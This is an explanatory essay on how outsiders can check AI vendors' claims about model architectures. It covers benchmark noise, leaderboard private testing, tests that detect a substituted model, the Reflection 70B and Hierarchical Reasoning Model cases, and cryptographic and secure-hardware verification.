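Suppose a fifth of the questions in a contract benchmark are hard. Plover, the invented model, gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, so it scores 80% overall. Its maker, Wexcombe, then starts sending the hard questions to a larger model rented from another company, which gets 85% of them right. The overall score rises to 89%, although Plover has not changed. Customers get a better service, but the nine-point gain does not come from Plover's architecture.

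*Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, notes that a benchmark reports results on specific items, such as 430 right answers out of 500, and that people care about the score because they expect it to generalize. A customer only needs it to generalize to similar requests to the same service. Using the score to support a claim about architecture requires a longer inference, from the performance of the whole service to the design of one part of the model.

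Of the five kinds of claim in a launch post, an independent benchmark most directly tests claims about behaviour, and about scaling if it covers many input lengths. It can't settle whether the architecture is new or whether it is responsible for the results, because two products usually differ in size, data and training as well as architecture.

A benchmark score can occasionally refute a claim about how a model works. Suppose Wexcombe says that Plover's fixed-size memory holds 8 million bits. A tester gives Plover a numbered list of a million random four-digit numbers and then asks for one entry. Each number carries about 13.3 bits, so the list contains about 13.3 million bits, more than the memory can hold. If Plover almost always returns the right entry, whichever one the tester asks for, it must be keeping or rereading the text in some other way. The tester has to ask after giving the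 list, because otherwise Plover would need to store only one number. A larger memory would require a longer list. A wrong answer would not confirm Wexcombe's claim, because a transformer can also fail at this task.

### Llama 4 and 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a leaderboard based on votes. Users see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that is D points ahead should win this share of its comparisons:

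1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, while the weights that people could download were for a different version. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank therefore got a different model from the one that was ranked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that nothing guaranteed a match between the version on the leaderboard and the one in a company's public API.

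"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. A few large companies could test many versions privately, publish the best score and withdraw the rest.

To measure how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point lead means winning 52.4% of comparisons, so a little luck was enough to gain several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

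The identical copies also allow a rough estimate of how much luck would raise the best score among 27 versions. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or roughly 22 points. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best one produces a further gain, which is genuine as long as the company releases that version.

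Training data can raise a benchmark score substantially without any change to the architecture. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model under a fixed budget, varying the share of Chatbot Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain was small on other tasks. A company that collects many users' prompts from the leaderboard could therefore climb it without building a generally better model.

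Some of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that it submitted models. They mainly propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. Either rule would also help with a product like SubQ, whose "nano variant" Appen tested at the longest inputs.

### Thirty questions

Even when the right version is tested once and honestly, the result can be mostly noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined small open models on mathematics tests. One of these, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single question moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. They varied conditions that many model developers don't report:

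| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

Noise of this size can look like an improvement. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, which was built from the same original model, averaged 37.0% and also did better on the other tests, so repeated runs can also confirm a gain.

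Running a 30-question test ten times gives a more precise average for those questions but doesn't make up for having so few, because a different model might do better on another 30. FastCuRL beat the original model by 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but by only 4.7 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

The effect of a new architecture may be smaller than any of these swings. In Yandex's ablation, the new architecture added 1.66 points. To distinguish two models that score about 68% and differ by that much, a tester with independent samples would need roughly this many questions for each:

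2 × 0.68 × 0.32 × (1.96 ÷ 0.0166)² ≈ 6,100

Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number.

### Questions nobody else can see

Models can learn public test questions during training, and Deußer and colleagues suspected that Jev had learned questions from MMLU this way. Private questions prevent this, but readers then have to trust whoever wrote them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts an evaluator as private if it hides any part of its process, even when the public supplies the votes, as on Chatbot Arena.

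The Jev Decision Index has moved in this direction. It is an unofficial project by apolinário, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face. In early October 2026 it ranked 70 models on the same 38 benchmarks, with Jev first at 57.91, and anyone could download the scoring code, according to the PyTorchKR roundup. By October 19, it had added private tests, and most of the ranking depended on them:

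Full score = 20% public benchmarks + 50% private tests of the same skills + 30% private tasks from new domains

These weights come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an analysis written by a language model. It reports that Jev 1.14 scored 61.53 and ranked 13th out of 174, behind twelve open rebuilds that each beat it by more than 0.9 points. If that is right, the argument that conventional parts are enough for Jev's results is stronger than it was in early October, when no rebuild had passed it. However, Jev's score can't be compared with its early October score because the tests had changed.

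On the public benchmarks alone, Jev scored 60.70 and ranked 20th. Its rank was better when the private tests were included, which is mild evidence that its rank didn't come from having seen the public questions in training. The formula implies an average of about 61.7 on the private parts. This higher average doesn't show that the private parts were easier for Jev, because the maintainers rescale the private scores using the results of 21 standard models.

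The Stochastic Parrot could recompute the totals but couldn't check the private tests. Readers would have no way to spot wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or a selection of topics that suits certain models. The public and full rankings agree on first place and on seven of the top ten models, which is reassuring, but one model moves 35 places between them. Readers can't tell whether that model had memorized public questions or whether the private ones are unfair to it. JevBench is easier to check because Benchmark Heaven publishes its test software, scoring rules and public questions.

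An index can also be only partly independent. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in its ranking of decision models from 25% to 45% to make the ranking harder to game. But 15% of the score comes from its implementation of a benchmark that TypeSafe designed. Running a vendor's test independently removes some sources of bias, but the vendor still chose what to measure.

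Testing a closed model also makes private questions less private, because maintainers have to send them to the vendor's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive. TypeSafe could keep the questions from any test of Jev in the same way, but it would not receive the reference answers. Maintainers can keep their questions private when they test open models on their own machines, but anyone can already inspect the architecture of those models.

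### Is it the model it claims to be?

A benchmark result is useful only if customers get the model that the benchmark's maintainers tested. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect a related problem, where a company charges for one model and secretly serves another.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare texts from an API with texts from a trusted copy of the model. The test works in four steps:

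1. Collect several completions of the same prompts from both sources.
2. For each pair of completions of the same prompt, count the positions where they have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the sources: the average number of matches within the first, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.
4. Shuffle the completions between the two groups many times and see how often chance produces a distance at least as large.

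For example, a trusted copy completes "Yesterday I saw" with "the red car" and "the red bus", while the API returns "the old car" and "an old car". There are three ways to divide these four completions into pairs:

| Division | Matches within each pair | Average between pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy and API | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First shuffle | 2 and 0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Second shuffle | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | −1 |

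The real division has the largest distance, but one in three random divisions would have a distance just as large, so four completions are far too few to show a difference. Gao and colleagues used 250 completions from each source, ten for each of 25 prompts. With that many, the test typically detected compressed weights or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected most cases of light retraining. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between some Llama models, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

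They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differed as much as another company's model would have. A failed test doesn't prove fraud, since a company might have compressed the weights to save money or made a mistake in its software. The paper discloses that one member of the team, Liang, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

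### What the tests miss

A dishonest company can make the tests much less effective. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large model with answers from a compressed version of it. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. On smaller models, it rarely detected compression even when every answer came from the compressed version.

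Other methods also have trouble detecting compression. Classifiers trained to recognize models by their writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that they were right only about half the time when distinguishing a model from its compressed version. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% after compression.

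Log-probabilities are much more sensitive, but many APIs don't return them, and the tester needs the original weights for comparison. Small differences are also normal. Cai and colleagues asked several services and their own machines for the most likely answer to 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A tester who uses too strict a test will wrongly accuse honest companies.

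A service can defeat a benchmark by recognizing well-known test questions and sending them to the advertised model, while a cheaper model answers everything else. Any test that uses familiar questions would then measure the advertised model rather than the one that users normally get.

### Closed products have no reference

All these tests need samples from the genuine model. For Llama, a tester can run Meta's weights. For a closed model sold by a reseller, the developer's API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method this way on three resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 produced measurably different answers from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. The study warns that passing the test wouldn't prove a reseller honest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries a cheaper test on 16 models, but that test also needs a reference fingerprint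 for each claimed model.

The same approach could check whether a company that resells Jev uses it, but it can't check TypeSafe's own claim, because TypeSafe's API is the only source of Jev. If the API secretly ran an ordinary transformer, the reference samples would come from that transformer too, and the test would find no difference.

A tester can still compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest this for detecting unannounced updates, and it could also help check whether a benchmark's results apply to the product on sale. If the benchmark's maintainers keep the answers they received, a customer can send the same questions from an ordinary account a month later. A difference would show that the service had changed or that it treats some accounts differently. This is easier with Jev than with a chatbot because Jev returns probabilities, which the tester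 can compare directly.

The tests could also give some evidence of where a model came from. Subquadratic built SubQ on an open model that it hasn't named, and a tester could measure how far SubQ's answers are from those of each candidate. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that those from the same family were closer to each other than those of the same size. But SubQ was trained on about a trillion more tokens, so it might now differ greatly even from the model it was built on. Gao and colleagues also think that similarity mainly reflects training data, so a small distance would be weak evidence about the architecture.

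### A benchmark for claims about architecture

A benchmark could bear more directly on an architecture if it measured accuracy and cost together as inputs get longer. For a model like Plover or SubQ Savant, it might work like this:

1. The vendor names one version of the model and keeps it available, unchanged, until the test is over.
2. The maintainers publish a program that generates questions. They then run it with a random number that nobody could have known before the vendor fixed the version, such as the result of a public lottery.
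3. They test six input lengths from 8,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 questions at each.
4. The vendor serves all the requests on the same known hardware with caching turned off, and the maintainers record the time to the first output token.
5. The maintainers run the same questions on open models with known architectures, including a standard transformer wherever it can handle the length.
6. They publish every prompt, answer, response time and version number.

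The public program solves much of the problem with private tests. Nobody can train on the exact questions in advance, but anyone can later regenerate them and check the answers. A vendor could still train on similar questions from the same program, so the maintainers should change the question types periodically.

With 400 questions, the standard error is two percentage points for a model that gets 80% right. If the inputs are close to their intended lengths of 8,000, 32,000, 128,000, 512,000, 2 million and 4 million tokens, asking all 400 questions at each length takes about 2.7 billion input tokens. At $1 per million, one run would cost about $2,700, with the 4-million-token inputs accounting for 60% of that.

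The type of question matters as much as the length, because an ordinary transformer can handle long inputs with the help of shortcuts:

| Type of question | Example in a long file of contracts | Shortcut that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fact | What is the penalty in contract 4,812? | None, since a search program can find it |
| Total | How many contracts allow early termination? | Passing only a few relevant passages to the model |
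| Chain | Who owes the debt after 12 transfers between companies? | Processing the file in separate pieces and combining short summaries |

A service that searched the file repeatedly could follow the chain, but each extra transfer would probably add time. The maintainers should therefore vary the number of transfers as well, and ask for only the final name so that the model doesn't spend time writing out the steps.

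If Plover answers all three types of question accurately and its time per token stays flat up to 4 million tokens, that would be strong evidence against a standard transformer and the simpler shortcuts. It would still be compatible with linear attention, a good sparse design like the one Subquadratic describes, or clever software around a conventional model. If the time per token stays flat but accuracy on totals and chains collapses, Plover may be fast simply because it uses little of the input. Interpreting such a drop requires comparing Plover with the open models, because these questions get harder with length for every architecture.

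The published answers would let others check the work. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend releasing prompts and outputs along with the code, and reporting how much scores vary between runs. Question-by-question results would also allow the paired comparison that was impossible for the 102 cases in the NOT JEV demo. Customers could compare the stored answers with those of the model they are paying for, to check whether it still behaves like the one in the benchmark.

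## What changes when the weights and code are released?

Releasing the weights and code lets outsiders examine the model itself, whereas even a good benchmark of a closed product measures the whole service. In 2024, users found within days that the model Reflection 70B didn't reach its advertised scores. In 2025, a research team roughly confirmed the performance of a small puzzle-solving model, but found that the brain-inspired design that had made it famous contributed very little.

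### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the innovation he claimed was a training method called reflection tuning, not a new architecture. According to The Decoder (2024), the model writes a preliminary answer, checks it for mistakes and then writes a corrected version. The startup Glaive, in which Shumer had a small investment, supplied the training data.

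Outside testers couldn't reproduce the scores, and VentureBeat (2024) reports that some people accused Shumer of fraud. By September 10, he had promised an investigation. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* adds that Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, admitted the advertised scores had not been reproducible.

Chaudhary published his findings almost a month after the launch. He had found a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an external API and inflated some of the mathematics scores. He released the weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code, along with new scores:

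| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |

The number of wrong answers on GSM8K's 1,319 problems rose from about 11 to 63, which lowered the score by about four percentage points. Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed.

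The corrected scores are still high, but they don't show that reflection tuning works. Showing that requires running the original Llama with the same evaluation code, which anyone can do because Meta published its weights.

### Was the hosted version really Claude?

Shumer's team also offered Reflection 70B through an API, and some users suspected that it was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hugging Face user gileneo opened a discussion on the site about the scores, where critics pointed to the way the API split text into tokens, its response to a certain tag, and answers that seemed to reveal its identity.

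Tokens can be useful evidence because companies use different tokenizers, so two models limited to ten tokens may stop at different points in the same sentence. But another user replied that the behaviour came from a reseller's broken setup and that nobody could reproduce it.

Chaudhary could reproduce some of the strange behaviour, but he denied that the API had used Claude or filtered words from its answers. He said Glaive had run the service on its own machines and Shumer had no access to them. A Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat answered that a month was long enough to train a new model that sometimes called itself Claude. Nobody could rule out that possibility, because files released in October can't show what ran on a server in September.

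A more innocent possibility is that the model learned to call itself Claude from training data that Claude had written. Another Reddit user found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in the data, which suggests that a chatbot had written much of it.

The lower scores are undisputed. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quotes Shumer's admission that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". The claims that the API at some point served Claude and that someone inflated the scores on purpose remain allegations.

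### A model inspired by the brain

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a better test of what a release can show about an architecture. Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, published the model and its code in June 2025. HRM solves puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives two or three examples of a hidden rule that turns one grid into another, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

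HRM has a fast low-level module for details and a slow high-level module for planning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe how they work together:

1. The low-level module updates its internal state twice, using the puzzle and the high-level module's current state.
2. The high-level module updates its own state once, using the result.
3. The two modules repeat these steps, and the model produces an answer.
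4. An outer loop feeds the internal states back in, and the model tries to improve the answer. It can do this up to 16 times.

With only 27 million parameters, HRM scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM's two modules are both four-layer transformers, so the claimed novelty was in how HRM connects and repeats them.

Wang and colleagues compare this structure to the brain, where slower regions guide faster ones. They measured how many dimensions the activity in each trained module effectively used, and the high-level module used about three times as many as the low-level one. The ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. They call this evidence correlational, since they didn't test whether the difference helps the model solve puzzles. Guan Wang, the founder of Sapient Intelligence, was less careful in a company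 press release, saying "Our model actually thinks and reasons like a person".

The paper included a comparison with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored about half as high. But the transformer lacked both the two-level design and the outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which of them raised the score.

### The ablations

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, verifies specialized systems like HRM only if they are open source. It ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles for $148.50. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, against a claimed 41%. With so few puzzles, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and the hidden puzzles may be somewhat harder. ARC Prize considered the claim approximately confirmed and the result impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2%.

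The team then looked for the source of the performance. It replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Figures from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, make it possible to separate the two-level design from the loop:

| Score on the public puzzles | Without the outer loop | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
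| Ordinary transformer | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The 21.0% comes from Sapient's own baseline and the other three numbers come from ARC Prize's analysis, so small differences between them may not mean much. The loop added 15 to 20 points. The two-level design added 3.3 points with the loop and nothing without it. Sapient had compared HRM with the loop to an ordinary transformer without the loop, and attributed the whole difference to the architecture.

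Even the 3.3-point gap may not come from the hierarchy. The public set has 400 puzzles, so the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points if the errors are independent. HRM also does more computation, since it runs its four-layer modules six times per loop, or 24 layers in total, while Sapient's ordinary transformer has eight. ARC Prize notes that the extra computation may explain part of the gap, and that it hadn't tuned the transformer's settings.

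Further ablations tested other parts of the method:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Run the two modules more or fewer times per loop | Lower in both cases |
| Train with up to two outer loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Train with up to eight outer loops instead of one | About twice as high |
| Always run 16 loops in training instead of letting the model learn when to stop | Slightly lower, by a few points at most |
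| Train on the 400 evaluation puzzles only, leaving out 560 others | Down from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The altered copies are puzzles with rotated grids or swapped colours. HRM solves many copies of each puzzle, reverses the changes in its answers and takes a vote. ARC Prize found that the copies helped more in training than in voting, and that using only 30 copies per puzzle came within 4% of the best result.

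The result for the 400 evaluation puzzles shows that most of HRM's score came from training on examples from the same puzzles it was tested on. This wasn't cheating, because the model never saw the solutions and the paper mentions the procedure. But HRM learned each puzzle's rule during training instead of working it out during the test. In the test, it receives only the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it never saw in training.

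The outer loop mattered a lot, and it belongs to the architecture in a broad sense because it is part of the computation. But ARC Prize points out that it resembles the loop in the Universal Transformer, an earlier design. The part that Sapient presented as new and compared to the brain contributed little.

### Sapient's response and a simpler successor

Sapient doesn't seem to have published a separate reply, but its researchers discussed the work with ARC Prize. They said they had also tried giving the model the examples directly, which worked well on larger datasets, but that identification numbers did significantly better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize didn't check this. Sapient isn't reported to have disputed the transformer comparison, and later research has accepted its conclusion. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), for example, leaves out the split between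 the modules because earlier ablations had found that it wasn't the core factor.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, used the open code to build a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that alternately updates an intermediate state and a proposed answer. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. The TRM paper won first place among the papers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

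Jolicoeur-Martineau also published ablations, which she noted were missing from the HRM paper. They measure accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With attention instead of a fixed mixing layer | 74.7% |
| With HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

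The training shortcut made the biggest difference. To adjust a model's weights, a training program works backward from the error through the steps that led to it. HRM's program traces only the last two of six steps, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that applies once the model's internal state has stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's state is unlikely to have settled when the shortcut is applied. Tracing a full round of steps raised TRM's accuracy by 31 points without changing the computation that produces an answer.

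These ablations also show how much a result can depend on the task. Removing attention helped with Sudoku, but without it the model solved none of the large mazes, compared with 85.3% with it. A vendor could honestly report only one of these results, and buyers would get opposite impressions of whether attention matters depending on which one it chose.

"Tiny" refers to TRM's number of weights, not its computation. In 16 loops, TRM performs the work of 672 layers by reusing the same two layers, compared with HRM's 384. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that, in general, sharing weights reduces a model's size much more than its computation. Comparing models with the same number of parameters can therefore hide a large difference in computation.

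Later work has further weakened the case for special recursive designs. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports matching TRM on the public puzzles with a small ordinary transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The code is public. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams exceeded 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, so the earlier scores are now mainly of historical interest.

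### Why an API wouldn't have been enough

If Sapient had kept HRM's weights and code secret and sold access to the model, ARC Prize could still have measured 32% on hidden puzzles, and Sapient could have said that this confirmed its brain-inspired architecture. The measurement would have been correct, but nobody outside the company could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

A customer can't use an API to replace the two modules with a transformer, train with one loop instead of 16, or leave out 560 training puzzles. Each of these experiments requires a new training run. Sending more puzzles to the finished model wouldn't show how a different model would have performed.

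An outsider might have noticed that the service was slow to respond to a new set of puzzles, since HRM has to train on a puzzle's examples before solving it. ARC Prize's run, which combined training and solving, took more than nine hours. The delay would have suggested that the service was training on the customer's puzzles, but not which network it was training.

### Most changes to the transformer don't help much

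HRM is not an unusual case. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) retested many published changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or had been developed in the codebase used for the test. The researchers suspected that many reported gains depend on implementation details.

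Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They trained 19 modified versions and a standard baseline, each with about 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens and compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks. (They count the baseline as a twentieth modification.)

To measure the role of luck, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, which gave a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Seven modifications were indistinguishable from the baseline, six looked worse and six looked better. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%:

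1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62

After a strict correction for this, only the improvements from HybridNorm and Softpick remained, and both were smaller than one point. HybridNorm failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds. Softpick still helped at that size but fell from first place to sixth.

Architecture may still matter. At the larger size, all seven promising modifications that completed training scored 0.9 to 1.7 points above the baseline. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every version, which puts any design that needs different settings at a disadvantage. One modification that failed in their test, HyperConnections, had worked for its developers in a much larger model.

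The study also excluded linear attention and other replacements for the transformer, so it isn't a direct test of claims like Subquadratic's. A design that is just as accurate but needs much less compute on long inputs would be valuable even if it didn't raise these benchmark scores. But the study is a good reason to doubt a vendor who credits a secret modification with a large gain in accuracy. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) supports the same doubt, since even architectures optimized for language data beat a standard transformer only slightly.

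### Weights, inference code, training code and data

Different parts of a release answer different questions:

| What the vendor releases | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | See the number and size of the layers, and compare the file with those of known models |
| Inference code as well | Run the model, follow every operation, time it on known hardware and switch off parts of it |
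| Evaluation code as well | Check how the vendor calculated its scores |
| Training code and data as well | Train versions with one part replaced, look for test questions in the data and measure the cost of a run |

Each list of numbers in a weights file usually has a label. If the design is familiar, an engineer can guess the missing code from the labels and the sizes of the lists, but this is much harder with a new design. TRM's weights would look like those of a two-layer network, because they don't record that the program runs the network 336 times per answer. The weights alone could therefore be least informative when a vendor claims a new architecture.

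The inference code contains those instructions, and sometimes details that the paper leaves out. Jolicoeur-Martineau found in HRM's public code that the method for learning when to stop requires a second run of the model at every training step, which the HRM paper doesn't directly show. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) used TRM's published weights to study how much of its performance comes from the architecture and how much from techniques such as voting over altered copies of each puzzle.

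The program that runs a model in a test can affect the score as much as the model does. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly with a program that threw away its private reasoning and cut off the oldest parts of the conversation. With the same weights, its score tripled when the program kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that choices like these at every stage make any two scores hard to compare. If a vendor releases a model without the code behind its advertised scores, people can still dispute whether outsiders ran the model properly.

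Switching off part of a finished model is also a poor substitute for training a model without it. ARC Prize took an HRM trained with up to 16 loops and limited it to one when answering. It scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one loop, so it scored at least 34%, compared with about 40% for the full method. Someone with only the weights and inference code would have seen a drop of about six points at most and could have concluded that the loop was a minor feature, even though training without it lowered the score by about 20 points.

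Training code is useful only to people who can afford to run it. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on ARC-AGI in about three days with four H100 chips, which many university groups could repeat. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that even this amount of computing far exceeded the limit in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Few outsiders could afford to run the same experiments on a large language model.

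### What stays open after a release

A claimed training cost is hard to verify even with complete code. In 2026, Sapient released HRM-Text, a language model with about a billion parameters. 量子位's *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注* (2026) reports that training it cost about $1,500, using 16 H100 chips for less than two days. That works out to at least $1.95 per chip-hour for at most 768 chip-hours, which is a plausible rental price.

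Because Sapient published the pretraining code, others can repeat the run if they have equivalent data. But the release doesn't show how many failed runs came before that one, or what they cost. A company could truthfully say that its model cost $1,500 after spending a hundred times as much to get the settings right. Others can also use the release to train an ordinary transformer with the same data and computing budget, which would be the best test of whether the architecture explains HRM-Text's performance.

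A release also leaves open whether the files are the ones behind the original announcement. Retraining the model wouldn't settle this, because random seeds and differences between chips normally produce slightly different weights. A similar result would show that the training method works, but not that the vendor used it. With partial releases like AlphaFold 3's, commercial users also have to rely on what academics find.

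Finally, the vendor may sell a different model from the one it released. A release provides the trusted copy needed for the statistical tests that detect substituted models. If TypeSafe published Jev's weights and code, a tester could send a few thousand new questions to both the released and hosted models and compare the probabilities. Close agreement would be strong evidence that the two were the same model that day, but TypeSafe could later replace the hosted one.

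## Can a vendor prove its claim without publishing the design?

Releasing weights and code lets outsiders check the most, but it also gives the design to competitors. Wexcombe, the invented company behind Plover, would rather prove its claims and keep the design secret. Cryptography and secure hardware can show which model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but they reveal much less about what kind of model it is. To learn that, outsiders need an auditor who has read the code or a law that makes the company disclose it.

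### Fixing a version with a commitment

A commitment works like a sealed envelope with a date on it. Wexcombe could make one in three steps:

1. It puts Plover's code and weights into one file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.
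3. It publishes the hash in a public log that records the date.

The hash reveals nothing about the architecture. A short file needs the random number because someone could otherwise guess a one-page description, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

The hash alone proves nothing about Plover, since Wexcombe could have committed to an ordinary transformer or an unrelated file. But if Wexcombe reveals the file in 2028, anyone can hash it and confirm that the company had exactly this model in 2026. Wexcombe could still cheat by committing to ten designs and revealing only the one that looks best in hindsight, so the log should show every commitment the company has made.

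A commitment is very easy to make, but it doesn't show that the API runs the committed file. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) calls proof of which version is running technically tractable and commercially useful, because it would tell users whether the model they get is the one that third parties evaluated. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can both provide this proof.

### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its memory or alter its programs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a secret model with secret questions:

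1. The enclave starts from a published program. The chip hashes this program and signs the hash with a key that can't leave the chip.
2. The vendor and the auditor check the signature. The vendor then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads an encrypted test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score.
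4. When a customer sends a prompt, an enclave loads the model and stops if its hash is wrong. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed link to the score.

The last step connects the tested model to the live service, which Appen's tests of SubQ didn't do.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was expensive to run. A compressed Llama 3.1 8B cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in an Amazon enclave on a CPU. The same model cost $2.61 on a CPU without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU at higher precision. The enclave run therefore cost 48 times as much as the GPU run, but the enclave itself accounts for only a factor of 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

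The signed statements convince only people who trust the chipmaker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing. The IT company noze notes in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that Nvidia's white paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee. This exclusion is serious if Wexcombe owns the machines, because the company under suspicion then has physical access to the chips. Renting the machines from a cloud provider reduces the risk.

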